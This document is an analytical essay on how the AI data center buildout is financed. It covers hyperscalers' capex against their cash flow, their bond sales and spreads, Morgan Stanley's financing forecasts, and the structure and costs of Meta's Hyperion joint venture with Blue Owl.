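Companies also rent computing power from each other. S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet told investors in July it was supplementing its own data centers with more expensive capacity from other cloud providers. This rented capacity doesn't count as capex. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's latest filing, some running past 2031. The total is more than five times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026, which suggests how much lies outside the ratio, though it may include equipment that will appear in capex later.

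### Do they need the money?

The simplest argument that the companies need outside financing is that their capital spending now exceeds their operating cash flow, and they have already started cutting other uses of cash. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the five companies' share buybacks peaked at $50 billion in a single quarter and have since fallen. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026.

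Alphabet has even sold new shares, which existing shareholders usually dislike because it reduces their portion of the company. It raised $85 billion in equity earlier in the year, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to The Decoder. 24/7 Wall St. took this as a sign of strain in *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), writing that "hyperscalers raise equity when they have to." Alphabet's shares fell 6 percent over the following month. Meta's fell 5 to 7 percent after a newspaper reported that it was considering a share sale of its own.

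But Alphabet raised more than it had to. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, a total of $41.1 billion, when its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Dividends and maturing debt may account for some of the difference. The rest must have gone into other investments or reserves, perhaps for the $63–73 billion of capex that Alphabet still has planned for the fourth quarter. Its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was still positive, at $19.7 billion, so it was raising money early, while investors were willing to provide it. It also sold shares as well as bonds, which suggests that it wanted to limit its debt, but a company can want that whether or not it has run out of money.

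The companies' borrowing in 2025 looks more like a choice than a necessity. The five issued $136 billion of debt that year, about a third of their capex, according to Advisor Perspectives. By Van Nieuwerburgh's account, their combined operating cash flow still exceeded their capex. As a group, they could have funded all of that capex without borrowing if they had returned less cash to shareholders or drawn on their savings. Oracle was an exception, since its capex already exceeded its operating cash flow.

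Microsoft's leasing is a second piece of evidence. Microsoft has the strongest cash flow of the five, yet it uses both finance leases and data centers that other companies build. Fitzgerald attributes the $5 billion cut in Microsoft's 2026 plan to late deliveries of this third-party capacity. A lack of cash can't be the reason Microsoft rents. It may want capacity sooner than it can build it, or want to be able to leave if demand disappoints. Either reason would remain after free cash flow recovered.

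The preference reading becomes less convincing in 2027. According to 王, the industry expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.3 trillion on capex that year. The four companies generated about $180 billion of operating cash flow in the third quarter. Annualizing that figure and adding 23 percent growth gives roughly $890 billion, which leaves a gap of about $400 billion. Even if the companies were still buying back shares at the peak rate of $50 billion a quarter, cancelling all buybacks would close only half the gap.

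"Need" here means what the companies need to carry out plans they have chosen. Amazon could end its deficit by building less. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead and can fund the plan, according to 鲍. Since Amazon ran a deficit of $42.4 billion over twelve months, he can only mean that it has savings to use and investors willing to lend. A company that believes it will lose its market by slowing down may feel it has little choice, but lenders should still distinguish between a borrower who could stop and one who could not.

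The need for outside money differs by company. Oracle needs it, and so does Amazon if it keeps to its plans without running down its savings. Microsoft does not need any yet. Alphabet raised more in 2026 than its deficit required but will probably need outside money in 2027, and Meta is a borderline case. Van Nieuwerburgh's cautious March wording, that the investment exceeds what the firms can "comfortably" fund, describes this group better than a general claim that they have run out of cash.

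### When free cash flow might recover

According to 王, S&P Global Ratings expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. If that is right, the cash shortfall would be temporary, lasting about three years.

A recovery by then would require capex growth to slow a great deal. The five had a ratio of 115 percent in the third quarter. If their operating cash flow grew 23 percent a year, they would get back to 100 percent in three years only if capex grew no more than about 17 percent a year. If capex instead grew another 70 percent in the first year, it would have to shrink slightly in each of the next two.

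Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, made the optimistic case to analysts. She said, as 龙 reports, that each project produces strong free cash flow once it is running, because the company has already paid for the building and the chips. A company's cash flow would therefore improve quickly if it stopped expanding. The same timing explains why all five companies can be profitable while three or four of them run short of cash. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but subtracted only $8.4 billion from its profit for depreciation, the wear on assets it already owns.

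How far capex can fall depends on how often the companies have to replace their chips. About 75 percent of Microsoft's capex now goes to short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50 percent a year ago, according to 财联社. If that equipment lasts only a few years, Microsoft will have to buy much of it again around the time S&P expects the recovery. Oracle's experience so far suggests that chips may stay useful for longer. Its customers renewed or replaced every expiring GPU contract in the quarter at 20 percent higher prices, 龙 reports, and most of those chips were at least four years old. But Oracle rented them out during a shortage of computing power, and they may be worth much less once the data centers now under construction open.

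## How much outside money is needed, and what bonds supply

The hyperscalers' cash shortfall is only part of the outside money that AI needs. When a landlord builds a data center and a hyperscaler rents it, the cost usually stays out of the hyperscaler's capex, but someone still has to finance it. Van Nieuwerburgh takes his figure for the total from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, where Patkar, Tyler and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, forecast $2.9 trillion of global spending on data centers from 2025 to 2028. They expected hyperscalers to pay $1.4 trillion of this from their own cash flow, leaving $1.5 trillion, just over half, for outside investors.

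In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh splits the debt in this forecast into about $800 billion of private credit (70 percent), $200 billion of corporate bonds (17 percent) and $150 billion of structured finance, here meaning securitization (13 percent). The other $350 billion of outside money comes from private equity, venture capital, governments and a few smaller sources.

Patkar and colleagues expected the hyperscalers to generate about $2.9 trillion of operating cash flow over the four years, as much as all the data centers would cost. The companies would put $1.6 trillion into capex, return $550 billion to shareholders and still have about $700 billion left. Morgan Stanley's "gap", the $1.5 trillion that outsiders would supply, arose because hyperscalers preferred to rent many of their data centers and because other companies were building too, not because the hyperscalers were short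 of cash. The estimate supports Van Nieuwerburgh's premise that outsiders pay for much of the buildout, but not his premise that the investment exceeds the sponsors' cash flow. The 2026 company results are much better evidence for the second premise.

The $800 billion estimate for private credit is also less certain than it looks. After subtracting cash flow, bonds and securitization, Patkar and colleagues had $1.15 trillion left. They assigned 70 percent of it to private credit and 30 percent to everything else, because construction projects often have roughly that mix of debt and equity. They admitted the forecast involved "some guesswork."

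### The revised forecast

Morgan Stanley has since changed its figures a great deal. Cyprys, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *AI: Financing the Next 10x Tech Cycle*, published the bank's new forecast in May:

| | July 2025 ($ billion) | May 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit | 800 | 700 |
| Investment-grade corporate bonds | 200 | 650 |
| Securitization and other debt | 150 | 400 |
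| All debt | 1,150 | 1,750 |
| Data center investment through 2028 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| Debt as a share of investment | 40% | 55% |

The September draft still uses the $2.9 trillion figure, according to Brown, so it probably understates how much of the money is debt. But the revision also weakens the paper's emphasis on private credit, because $450 billion of the $600 billion increase in debt comes from corporate bonds, the easiest kind of borrowing for outsiders to see.

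Tirupattur, Morgan Stanley's chief fixed income strategist, said on a podcast in June that the bank had wrongly assumed that no hyperscaler would borrow more than the largest telecom companies, that nearly all the bonds would be in dollars, and that companies would pay for chips entirely with equity.

Even the new total looks low. Cyprys and colleagues expect the five hyperscalers' capex to be $788 billion in 2026, $1,120 billion in 2027 and $1,288 billion in 2028, or $3.2 trillion in all, without any spending by landlords or AI labs. Some of this capex isn't for data centers, but probably not enough for the new total to cover landlords' and labs' spending too. In October a fund manager at Morgan Stanley's investment arm put AI data center investment at $5 trillion by 2030, according to Eastmoney's *摩根士丹利Vishal Khanduja* (2026).

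Investors have supplied the money quickly so far. Borrowers worldwide raised nearly $236 billion of AI-related debt in the first five months of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, according to The Star's *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). If the full-year total exceeds $500 billion, as the article forecasts, borrowers will have raised more than a quarter of the $1.75 trillion in 2026 alone.

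### How 40 percent debt becomes 73 percent

According to the March draft, equity pays for about 60 percent of the whole investment and debt for 40 percent. Debt often pays for 70 to 80 percent of the buildings and their power supply, a higher share because the sponsors spend most of their own money on chips, while outside lenders mostly finance construction.

Morgan Stanley's original figures fit this explanation neatly. Of the $2.9 trillion, $1.6 trillion is for chips and servers and $1.3 trillion for the data centers that house them. Suppose that sponsors pay for all the chips, with their cash flow and their own bonds, and that outsiders pay for all the buildings:

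| | Cost ($ billion) | Sponsors' cash | Sponsors' bonds | Outside equity | Private credit and securitization | Debt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 1,600 | 1,400 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Buildings | 1,300 | 0 | 0 | 350 | 950 | 73% |
| Total | 2,900 | 1,400 | 200 | 350 | 950 | 40% |

The second row matters most to a lender financing a building, because the $1.4 trillion that sponsors put into chips protects the loan only if a lease or guarantee requires the sponsor to pay.

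The table is an extreme case, since hyperscalers own many buildings outright. If they paid cash for $300 billion of the buildings, the $950 billion of outside debt would equal 95 percent of the cost of the remaining buildings. That is more than lenders normally accept, so some of the debt would have to pay for chips instead.

Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus leads to the same conclusion. It costs $8.2 billion, of which $2.6 billion is for the building and power connections. A 75 percent loan on that $2.6 billion is $1.95 billion, or 24 percent of the cost of the whole campus. Reaching 40 percent requires borrowing another $1.3 billion for the computing equipment, either by selling corporate bonds or by using the chips as collateral. The two leverage figures are compatible only if debt already pays for a fair amount of hardware.

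### Why ordinary bonds are cheap

An ordinary corporate bond is the simplest way for a hyperscaler to borrow. When Amazon sells one, the whole company owes the money. The bond is unsecured, so its holders have no special claim on any building. But they can collect from everything the company earns, including from shopping and advertising, so one empty data center poses little risk to them.

Investors therefore accept a low interest rate. Patkar and colleagues put the average cost of investment-grade bonds at about 5 percent in mid-2025. Developers who leased data centers to hyperscalers typically wanted a return in the high single digits or more. At 9 percent, for example, leasing a $1 billion data center would cost $40 million a year more than financing it with bonds. These bonds also trade easily in a market worth many trillions of dollars, and many pension funds and insurers want debt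 that lasts for decades.

Despite the price, Patkar and colleagues expected the companies to sell only $200 billion of bonds by the end of 2028. They saw three possible limits, and the last two years have tested all three.

**Credit ratings.** A company that borrows too much loses its high rating and has to pay more. S&P compares a company's debt with its EBITDA, its yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. The debt figure is net of cash and includes leases, so a company can't protect its rating simply by renting instead of buying. A company's room to borrow is:

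**room = maximum ratio × EBITDA − net debt**

| | Maximum ratio | EBITDA, 2025 estimate ($ billion) | Net debt ($ billion) | Room ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1.0 | 172 | −55 | 227 |
| Amazon | 1.5 | 156 | 59 | 175 |
| Microsoft | 1.0 | 161 | 29 | 132 |

Alphabet had more cash than debt, so its net debt was negative. Together the three could have added $534 billion of debt without a downgrade, more than twice what Patkar and colleagues expected the whole sector to add through 2028. Ratings did not limit these companies' borrowing in 2025, although Oracle, with more debt and a lower rating, had much less room to borrow.

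That room is shrinking slowly. According to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill 2026), hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion. Each additional dollar of EBITDA came with $1.13 of additional debt. If each company kept borrowing at that rate, Alphabet and Microsoft would eventually approach their maximum ratios, while Amazon would stay below its maximum.

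Bond funds avoid lending too much to a single company, however safe it is. Patkar and colleagues therefore assumed that no hyperscaler could have much more than $85 billion of dollar bonds outstanding, roughly what AT&T and Comcast each owed. By that measure Amazon had room for only another $35 billion, but it has sold $63 billion of dollar bonds in 2026 alone. The limit has not proved firm, but companies have had to work around it by selling bonds in euros, pounds, yen and other currencies, and by offering investors better terms.

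**Share valuations.** Shareholders pay high prices for companies with strong cash flow and little debt. Patkar and colleagues thought that managers would avoid heavy borrowing to protect those prices, and that this concern would restrain them more than any rating agency would. This seems plausible for 2025, when Aldasoro and colleagues also found that the big AI companies had historically carried less debt than other American firms. But the companies' later borrowing suggests that their managers were less reluctant to borrow than Patkar and colleagues thought, or that they cared more about the race to build.

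### What the companies have sold

By mid-November 2025 the hyperscalers had issued $121 billion of bonds that year, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five (Fortune, 2025). Investor demand was strong, with Meta's $30 billion sale drawing a record $125 billion of orders and Amazon's drawing about $80 billion, according to UBS's *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding*. Bank of America expected issuance to stay roughly steady in 2026, at about $100 billion, according to The DESK's *BofA: deluge of hyperscaler issuance steady at US$100bn in 2026*.

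The companies then sold almost twice as much. Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at the fund company Invesco, gives these totals for 2026 up to the end of November:

| | Dollar bonds ($ billion) | Foreign-currency bonds ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 36 | 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Meta | 25 | – | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | – | 25 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
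| All five | 158 | 71 | 229 |

Almost a third of the money came from bonds in foreign currencies. The companies' ranking by borrowing roughly follows their cash flow, except that Alphabet borrowed much more than its deficit.

Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of bonds in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). With the $229 billion already sold in 2026, the total would reach $649 billion by the end of 2027, roughly matching Morgan Stanley's revised forecast of $650 billion a year early. Some of those bonds, however, will only replace old ones that fall due.

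Hyperscalers' debt is still a small part of the bond market. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* puts their outstanding bonds at about $520 billion, or roughly 5 percent of the $9.8 trillion US investment-grade market. In mid-2025 they accounted for about 2 percent of that market and roughly 20 percent of the value of the S&P 500.

Their share of new bonds is larger. According to Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?*, Morgan Stanley expected $2.25 trillion of US investment-grade bonds in 2026, including $400 billion, or 18 percent, from hyperscalers and related infrastructure borrowers. The five hyperscalers' own dollar bonds make up about 7 percent of the expected total.

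### What investors charge

A bond's *spread* is the extra yield it pays over a US Treasury bond of similar length, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In the first half of 2025, technology companies' spreads were about 15 basis points below the investment-grade average, so investors considered their bonds safer than most.

That advantage began to shrink in the autumn. Fortune reported that between 1 September and 14 November 2025, the spread rose by 48 basis points for Oracle, 15 for Meta and 10 for Alphabet. *Shifts in Credit Markets for the AI Buildout* (Tirupattur, 2026) reports that hyperscalers' spreads widened "meaningfully" again in the summer of 2026. The increase was largest for ordinary unsecured bonds and much smaller for securitized debt on data centers that already had tenants. In August Alphabet had to offer a large discount to complete a bond sale,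 less than a year after investors had ordered four times as many Meta bonds as were for sale.

The portfolio managers quoted by BNN Bloomberg want higher yields to compensate for the amount of debt and the uncertainty about how much more is coming, not because they fear the companies will default. Brill has a similar view and is holding back cash because he expects these bonds to get cheaper. As a buyer, he would benefit from higher yields, but he is also following his own advice.

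The higher spreads cost the strongest companies very little. Another 10 basis points on all $80 billion of Alphabet's 2026 bonds would add $80 million a year to its interest bill, compared with the roughly $200 billion it plans to spend on capex. Tirupattur says the best-rated companies expect returns above 25 percent on this investment and will not slow down because of a modest rise in borrowing costs.

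Brill sees no effect of the AI borrowing on the broader bond market so far, and says the average investment-grade spread was still just under 80 basis points at the end of November.

### Does everyone else pay more?

Brown concludes from the September draft that the hyperscalers are now competing for money with anybody else who needs to borrow, from the US government with its $2 trillion yearly deficit to a family that wants a mortgage.

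The argument depends on how differently borrowers respond to interest rates. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that the companies are so "gung-ho" that recent rate rises and high long-term yields will not deter much of the building. An extra half a percentage point on $100 billion costs a hyperscaler $500 million a year, and it hopes to earn $25 billion. A homebuyer expects no such return. On a 30-year mortgage of $400,000, a rise from 6.5 to 7 percent adds about $130 to the monthly payment, which is enough to keep some people from buying. If total savings grow slowly and the hyperscalers will pay almost any rate, less is left for other borrowers.

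The evidence so far is against this for other companies. Outside AI, corporate spreads were near their historical lows in September, and new bonds often drew far more orders than the sellers needed. BNN Bloomberg cites a fund manager who saw pharmaceutical and insurance companies finance acquisitions with little or no discount, because buyers wanted something other than hyperscaler debt. AI borrowing may even have made it slightly cheaper for those companies to issue bonds. Total US corporate issuance also rose 30 percent in the first eight months of the year, to $1.9 trillion, which makes a shortage of willing lenders unlikely.

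But spreads can't settle the question for governments and homebuyers, because they only measure the difference from Treasury yields. If AI investment pushes up Treasury yields, every borrower pays more even if spreads don't change. Current prices are consistent with this. Brill reports that investment-grade yields are near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade, even though spreads are low. Most of the high cost of borrowing must therefore come from Treasury yields.

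But high Treasury yields have other good explanations, including the federal deficit. The hyperscalers' $229 billion of bonds is only about a ninth of that deficit, and even all AI-related debt worldwide in 2026 is likely to be closer to a quarter.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use an economic model to infer from investment data how likely a very large AI-driven expansion is. They estimate that the prospect raises the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point, which would cost $10 billion a year on $2 trillion of new government debt. In models of this type, though, interest rates would rise even if hyperscalers paid for everything with their own cash, because people who expect to be richer later want to save less now. The result makes it more plausible that AI affects mortgages but does not show that the hyperscalers'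 borrowing is the cause.

The total amount of investment could raise interest rates for everyone, and the source of the money matters less than the paper's emphasis on outside financing suggests. When Alphabet cancels a share buyback to build a data center, its shareholders don't receive cash that they might have lent to somebody else. Savings used for a data center can't finance a house, whether or not they passed through the bond market.

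Cyprys and colleagues at Morgan Stanley think fears about a shortage of money are exaggerated. They count about $256 trillion of savings held by households and institutions worldwide, of which a $10 trillion AI buildout would need only 4 percent. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the money does not exist, but it does little to settle the worry about its price, because people have already invested nearly all of those savings and will want a better return before they move them. Morgan Stanley also earns fees from the borrowing. It led or co-led about $65 billion of AI-related bond deals in under three months at the end of 2025, more than any other large US bank, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Climbs Debt Rankings as Go-To Bank for AI Bonanza* (2025).

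AI investment could also raise interest rates through inflation. The builders compete for electricians, electricity and chips as well as money, which can push up prices and lead the Federal Reserve to raise rates for everybody. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, accepts that this pressure is real in the short run. He argues that the Fed should not automatically respond with higher rates, because they would also discourage investment that could later make the economy more productive.

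The companies most likely to lose out soon may be in the AI industry itself. Tirupattur expects higher borrowing costs to restrain smaller data center developers, including former bitcoin miners, that have weak credit ratings and can't count on a 25 percent return. If hyperscalers keep selling bonds at almost any price, these developers could have to cancel projects long before a hyperscaler does, unless a hyperscaler signs a lease that lets them borrow on the strength of its credit.

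## Leases and joint ventures: Meta's Hyperion data center

A hyperscaler's signature on a lease lets a weak developer borrow because lenders care most about who will pay the rent. Suppose an SPV borrows $90 million to build a data center for Harbor Cloud and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over 20 years:

| Interest rate | Loan payment per year ($ million) | Total over 20 years ($ million) |
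|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 | 144 |
| 9% | 9.9 | 197 |

Harbor's rent has to cover these payments and leave the landlord a profit, so Harbor repays the whole loan with interest even though it never signs it. Lenders charge the SPV about 5 percent if they trust Harbor to pay rent for 20 years. Otherwise they charge more, which raises Harbor's rent by about $2.6 million a year.

On 1 December 2026, SpaceX signed a lease with rent explicitly structured as a loan repayment. A company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment and lease them to SpaceX. According to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), SpaceX pays 15 percent of the cost of each batch upfront, then quarterly rent equal to one-nineteenth of the remaining cost plus interest at about 8.28 percent. On $1 billion of financed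 equipment, the first quarter's rent would be $53 million of principal and $21 million of interest, and SpaceX would repay the full amount in 19 quarters.

The interest rate depends heavily on whose promise to pay supports the debt. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares this year's loans for AI hardware and power equipment. CoreWeave, a cloud company with a junk credit rating, paid about 7 percent on a loan backed by its contract with Meta, while its loans as a whole ranged from 7 to 15 percent. Fermi, an energy developer, paid 12.3 to 16.9 percent on loans secured on its turbines and other equipment. These loans differ in other ways, but the contract with Meta evidently lowered CoreWeave's rate by several percentage points.

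Landlords and lenders want long leases because they need decades to recover the cost of a building, but tenants increasingly want short ones. In his March slides, Van Nieuwerburgh put traditional data center leases at 10 to 15 years and AI leases at 4 to 6 years, roughly the working life of the chips. His main example, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, has an unusual contract meant to satisfy both sides. His figures for Hyperion were the same in October as in March, although his estimate of the whole US buildout kept changing. The October working paper puts the total at nearly $9 trillion, down from $10.3 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026).

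### The sale to Blue Owl

Meta started building Hyperion in December 2024 as its only owner. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project for about $2.5 billion to funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm known for private credit. Van Nieuwerburgh writes in the March draft that the resulting joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in the largest investment-grade corporate debt issue in US history.

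The slides list $27.3 billion of debt and $30.425 billion of assets, so debt is about 90 percent of assets. That leaves $3.125 billion of equity. Blue Owl's 80 percent share of the equity is $2.5 billion, which is consistent with the price it paid. If Beignet had borrowed only 75 percent of the assets' value, that share would have cost about $6.1 billion.

The size of the debt is also in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, where buildings and power connections cost $13 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Hyperion's first 2.06 GW would cost about $27 billion, the same figure Meta (2025) gave for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. That figure excludes chips, which would add about $58 billion at the model's prices, so even with outside financing Meta would have to find most of the money for a working campus.

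Meta described the cash differently in its announcement, saying that Blue Owl's funds paid about $7 billion into the joint venture, which then paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta had contributed land and half-finished buildings, so the $3 billion probably covered some of what it had already spent. The $7 billion is consistent with a $2.5 billion equity price if Blue Owl borrowed the rest, and Meta said that debt would fund part of Blue Owl's capital.

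The 90 percent debt share may not describe the whole campus. Meta said that each partner would fund its own share of the $27 billion, which makes Meta's part $5.4 billion. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* calls the borrower Beignet Investor LLC and describes the debt as financing Beignet's partnership with Meta. This suggests that Beignet is Blue Owl's side of the venture rather than the venture itself. If so, Meta's $5.4 billion comes on top of the $30.4 billion, and debt is about 76 percent of the total. That share would be ordinary for a data center but far above Meta's own leverage, which Van Nieuwerburgh puts at 25 percent of book value and 4 percent of market value at the end of 2025.

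### Five short leases and a guarantee

Meta is the only tenant. It has signed five consecutive four-year leases, which run from 2029 to 2049, when the bond matures. At the end of each lease, it can give up all or part of the campus.

Without further protection, few lenders would have accepted this. A lender would have had four years of certain rent against a debt with 20 years left to run, on a building designed for one tenant. Meta therefore added a *residual value guarantee*. If it leaves, the owners put the site up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum:

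**Meta's payment = guaranteed minimum value − sale price, or zero if the sale price is higher**

Van Nieuwerburgh's slides say that the guaranteed amounts are large enough for the bond to be paid off. The minimum can therefore fall over time as Beignet repays its debt. The table estimates how much Beignet would still owe at each date when Meta can leave, assuming that it repays nothing before mid-2029 and then makes equal yearly payments of about $2.5 billion, including interest:

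| Meta's lease ends in | Debt still owed ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 24.2 |
| 2037 | 20.3 |
| 2041 | 15.1 |
| 2045 | 8.5 |
| 2049 | 0 |

Meta says the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. That period includes the first four dates, and nothing is left to guarantee by the last one. Lenders are therefore in almost the same position as if Meta had signed a single 20-year lease, although Meta says its payment is capped and subject to "certain conditions".

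### Renewing or leaving in 2037

The annual rent can be estimated from the debt payments. 许超 reports that Hyperion's debt coverage is about 1.15, so the project's income is about 15 percent higher than its debt payments. With payments of $2.5 billion a year, the income is about $2.9 billion. It could fall by about 13 percent before Beignet had trouble paying.

Suppose that Meta's second lease is about to end in 2037. Beignet still owes $20.3 billion, and the guaranteed minimum is the same amount. The campus is worth either slightly more than this or, if AI demand has disappointed, only $14 billion:

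| | Meta renews for four years ($ billion) | Meta leaves, site sells for $22 billion ($ billion) | Meta leaves, site sells for $14 billion ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta pays | 11.5 in rent | 0 | 6.3 under the guarantee |
| Lenders receive | 10.0, with 15.1 still owed | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Owners receive | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0 |

Lenders get their money back in every column. In the last column, the owners, mainly Blue Owl, lose their whole stake, and Meta absorbs the rest of the loss.

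In the bad case, leaving would cost Meta $6.3 billion and staying would cost $11.5 billion. Leaving is therefore better if Meta values another four years in the campus at less than $5.2 billion. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because Meta may still have to pay under the guarantee in 2041 if it renews.

The right to leave is most useful if Meta's own plans change, or if it chose the wrong location or design, but other companies still want the campus. Meta could then leave and pay little or nothing. If demand for AI computing collapses everywhere, however, the site will sell for very little and Meta will owe most of the remaining debt.

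### What the borrowing cost

S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, but it paid 6.58 percent. According to the March draft, that is at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest over the life of the bond at more than $5 billion, which Meta pays through higher rent. The slides give more precise figures of 1.2 percentage points and $5.7 billion.

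It would be easy to get this sum wrong, because Beignet repays the bond gradually and interest is due only on what it still owes. With interest alone until mid-2029 and equal payments afterwards, the calculation gives:

| Extra interest rate | Extra cost if all repaid in 2049 ($ billion) | Extra cost if repaid gradually ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 percentage points | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| 1.2 percentage points | 7.7 | 5.8 |

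The slides' figure of $5.7 billion is almost exactly right if the debt is repaid gradually. "More than $5 billion" is also right if the difference in interest rates was slightly above one percentage point. But the extra interest is spread over almost 24 years, and a dollar paid in 2045 is worth much less than a dollar now. Discounted at the 5.4 percent Meta would have paid on its own debt, the extra cost is about $3.4 billion in 2025 money, or 12 percent of the amount borrowed.

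Investors soon bid up the bonds, which had been sold at a yield of 6.58 percent. The slides show the price rising from 100 to 110, which lowered the yield for new buyers to 5.68 percent, then falling to 106 by March. If Meta's ordinary borrowing cost stayed the same, the 1.2-point gap between that cost and the bonds' yield had shrunk by three-quarters at the peak. The asset manager PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds, about two-thirds of the total, and made around $2 billion. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

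The price rise suggests that much of the bond's extra interest had little to do with the risk of the campus. Beignet had to sell a very large and unfamiliar bond, and most of it went to one buyer, who could bargain. The bond is also harder to resell than Meta's own bonds. Only large institutions can trade it, and index funds have no reason to buy it because the main bond indices leave it out. Beignet also doesn't have to file annual accounts with the US securities regulator. By the summer of 2026, investors were pricing the bond "closer to Treasuries than AI", according to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026). Meta does not benefit from the higher price, because its rent has to cover the bond's original interest rate.

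### Why would Meta pay more?

Investors wanted far more of Meta's bonds that autumn than it sold, so the company could surely have borrowed another $27 billion itself at a somewhat higher yield. It chose a more expensive form of financing, and Van Nieuwerburgh gives three reasons: flexibility, its credit rating and its share price.

Flexibility is a weaker reason for the lease than it seems, because Meta could also sell and leave if it owned the campus and had borrowed against it. If it still owed $20.3 billion and sold the campus for $14 billion, it would have to cover the remaining $6.3 billion, the same amount it would owe under the guarantee. Under the lease, Blue Owl takes the first loss, but only up to its $2.5 billion of equity, and it receives 80 percent of any profit in return. The arrangement adds $3.4 billion in interest, which is a lot to pay for so little protection.

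Protecting Meta's credit rating is a better reason for the deal, though probably not a decisive one. S&P normally counts leases as debt, but according to the slides, it excludes both Hyperion's later leases and the guarantee because neither is likely enough on its own to count. The deal therefore left Meta with more room to borrow before a downgrade, but Meta already had a lot. Its market value was $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so borrowing another $27.3 billion would have raised its leverage from 4 percent to about 5.5 percent of market value.

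Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the share price matters most. Investors pay more for a dollar of profit from a software company than from an infrastructure company, partly because a software company needs less capital to earn it. Suppose a company makes a profit of $60 million on $400 million of assets, a return of 15 percent. If it buys a $100 million data center, its return drops to 12 percent until the data center earns something. If it rents the data center and keeps it off its balance sheet, its return stays at 15 percent.

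The extra $3.4 billion is 0.2 percent of Meta's market value, so the deal pays for itself if it keeps Meta's shares 0.2 percent higher. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh writes that the benefits "far outweigh" the cost, but he does not measure the gains. There may be none if shareholders value Meta according to what it really owes. They have had the chance to do so, because Meta announced the guarantee in a press release and its auditor, EY, drew attention to the decision to leave the debt off the balance sheet, as IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports.

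The deal's effect is easier to see in capex and free cash flow, which some investors also watch. If the joint venture spends evenly until mid-2029, Blue Owl's share of construction comes to about $1.5 billion a quarter. Without the deal, Meta's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 would have been around minus $3.6 billion instead of minus $2.1 billion. The difference is modest next to Meta's capex, but it would grow if Meta financed several campuses this way.

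The share price is therefore the most plausible of the three reasons, mainly because the other two are weak. Outsiders cannot easily tell what Meta's managers expected from the deal. The managers may also have wanted to test a new source of money before they needed it.

### Who bears which risk?

Meta has kept most of the risk in Hyperion:

| What goes wrong | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Construction costs more than planned | The owners for the first 5 percent, then Meta |
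| The campus opens late | Meta, which owes rent anyway |
| Meta leaves and the site has lost value | Blue Owl and Meta lose their equity, then Meta pays the shortfall up to the cap |
| The shortfall is above the cap | Lenders |
| Meta cannot pay | The owners, then lenders |
| The campus is worth little after 2049 | The owners |

Van Nieuwerburgh says in his slides only that Meta bears all construction risk. The details come from the investment blogger findvalue23, who writes in *Study: META & Blue Owl JV* that Meta covers overruns beyond 105 percent of the budget. On a budget of $27 billion, the owners would pay the first $1.35 billion of any overrun. The leases begin on 1 June 2029 whether or not the buildings are ready. If they are late, Meta pays the full rent and gets the money back gradually as credits.

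Lenders depend almost entirely on Meta. If Beignet fails, they have no general claim on Meta, only a claim on the campus and whatever Meta owes in rent or under the guarantee. If Meta went bankrupt, it could default on both the rent and the guarantee, probably when the campus was hard to sell. Van Nieuwerburgh mentions this risk only briefly, and it is remote for now because Meta earns its money from advertising. But the bond's A+ rating mostly reflects Meta's credit and is only a weak guide to whether the campus would keep its value without Meta.

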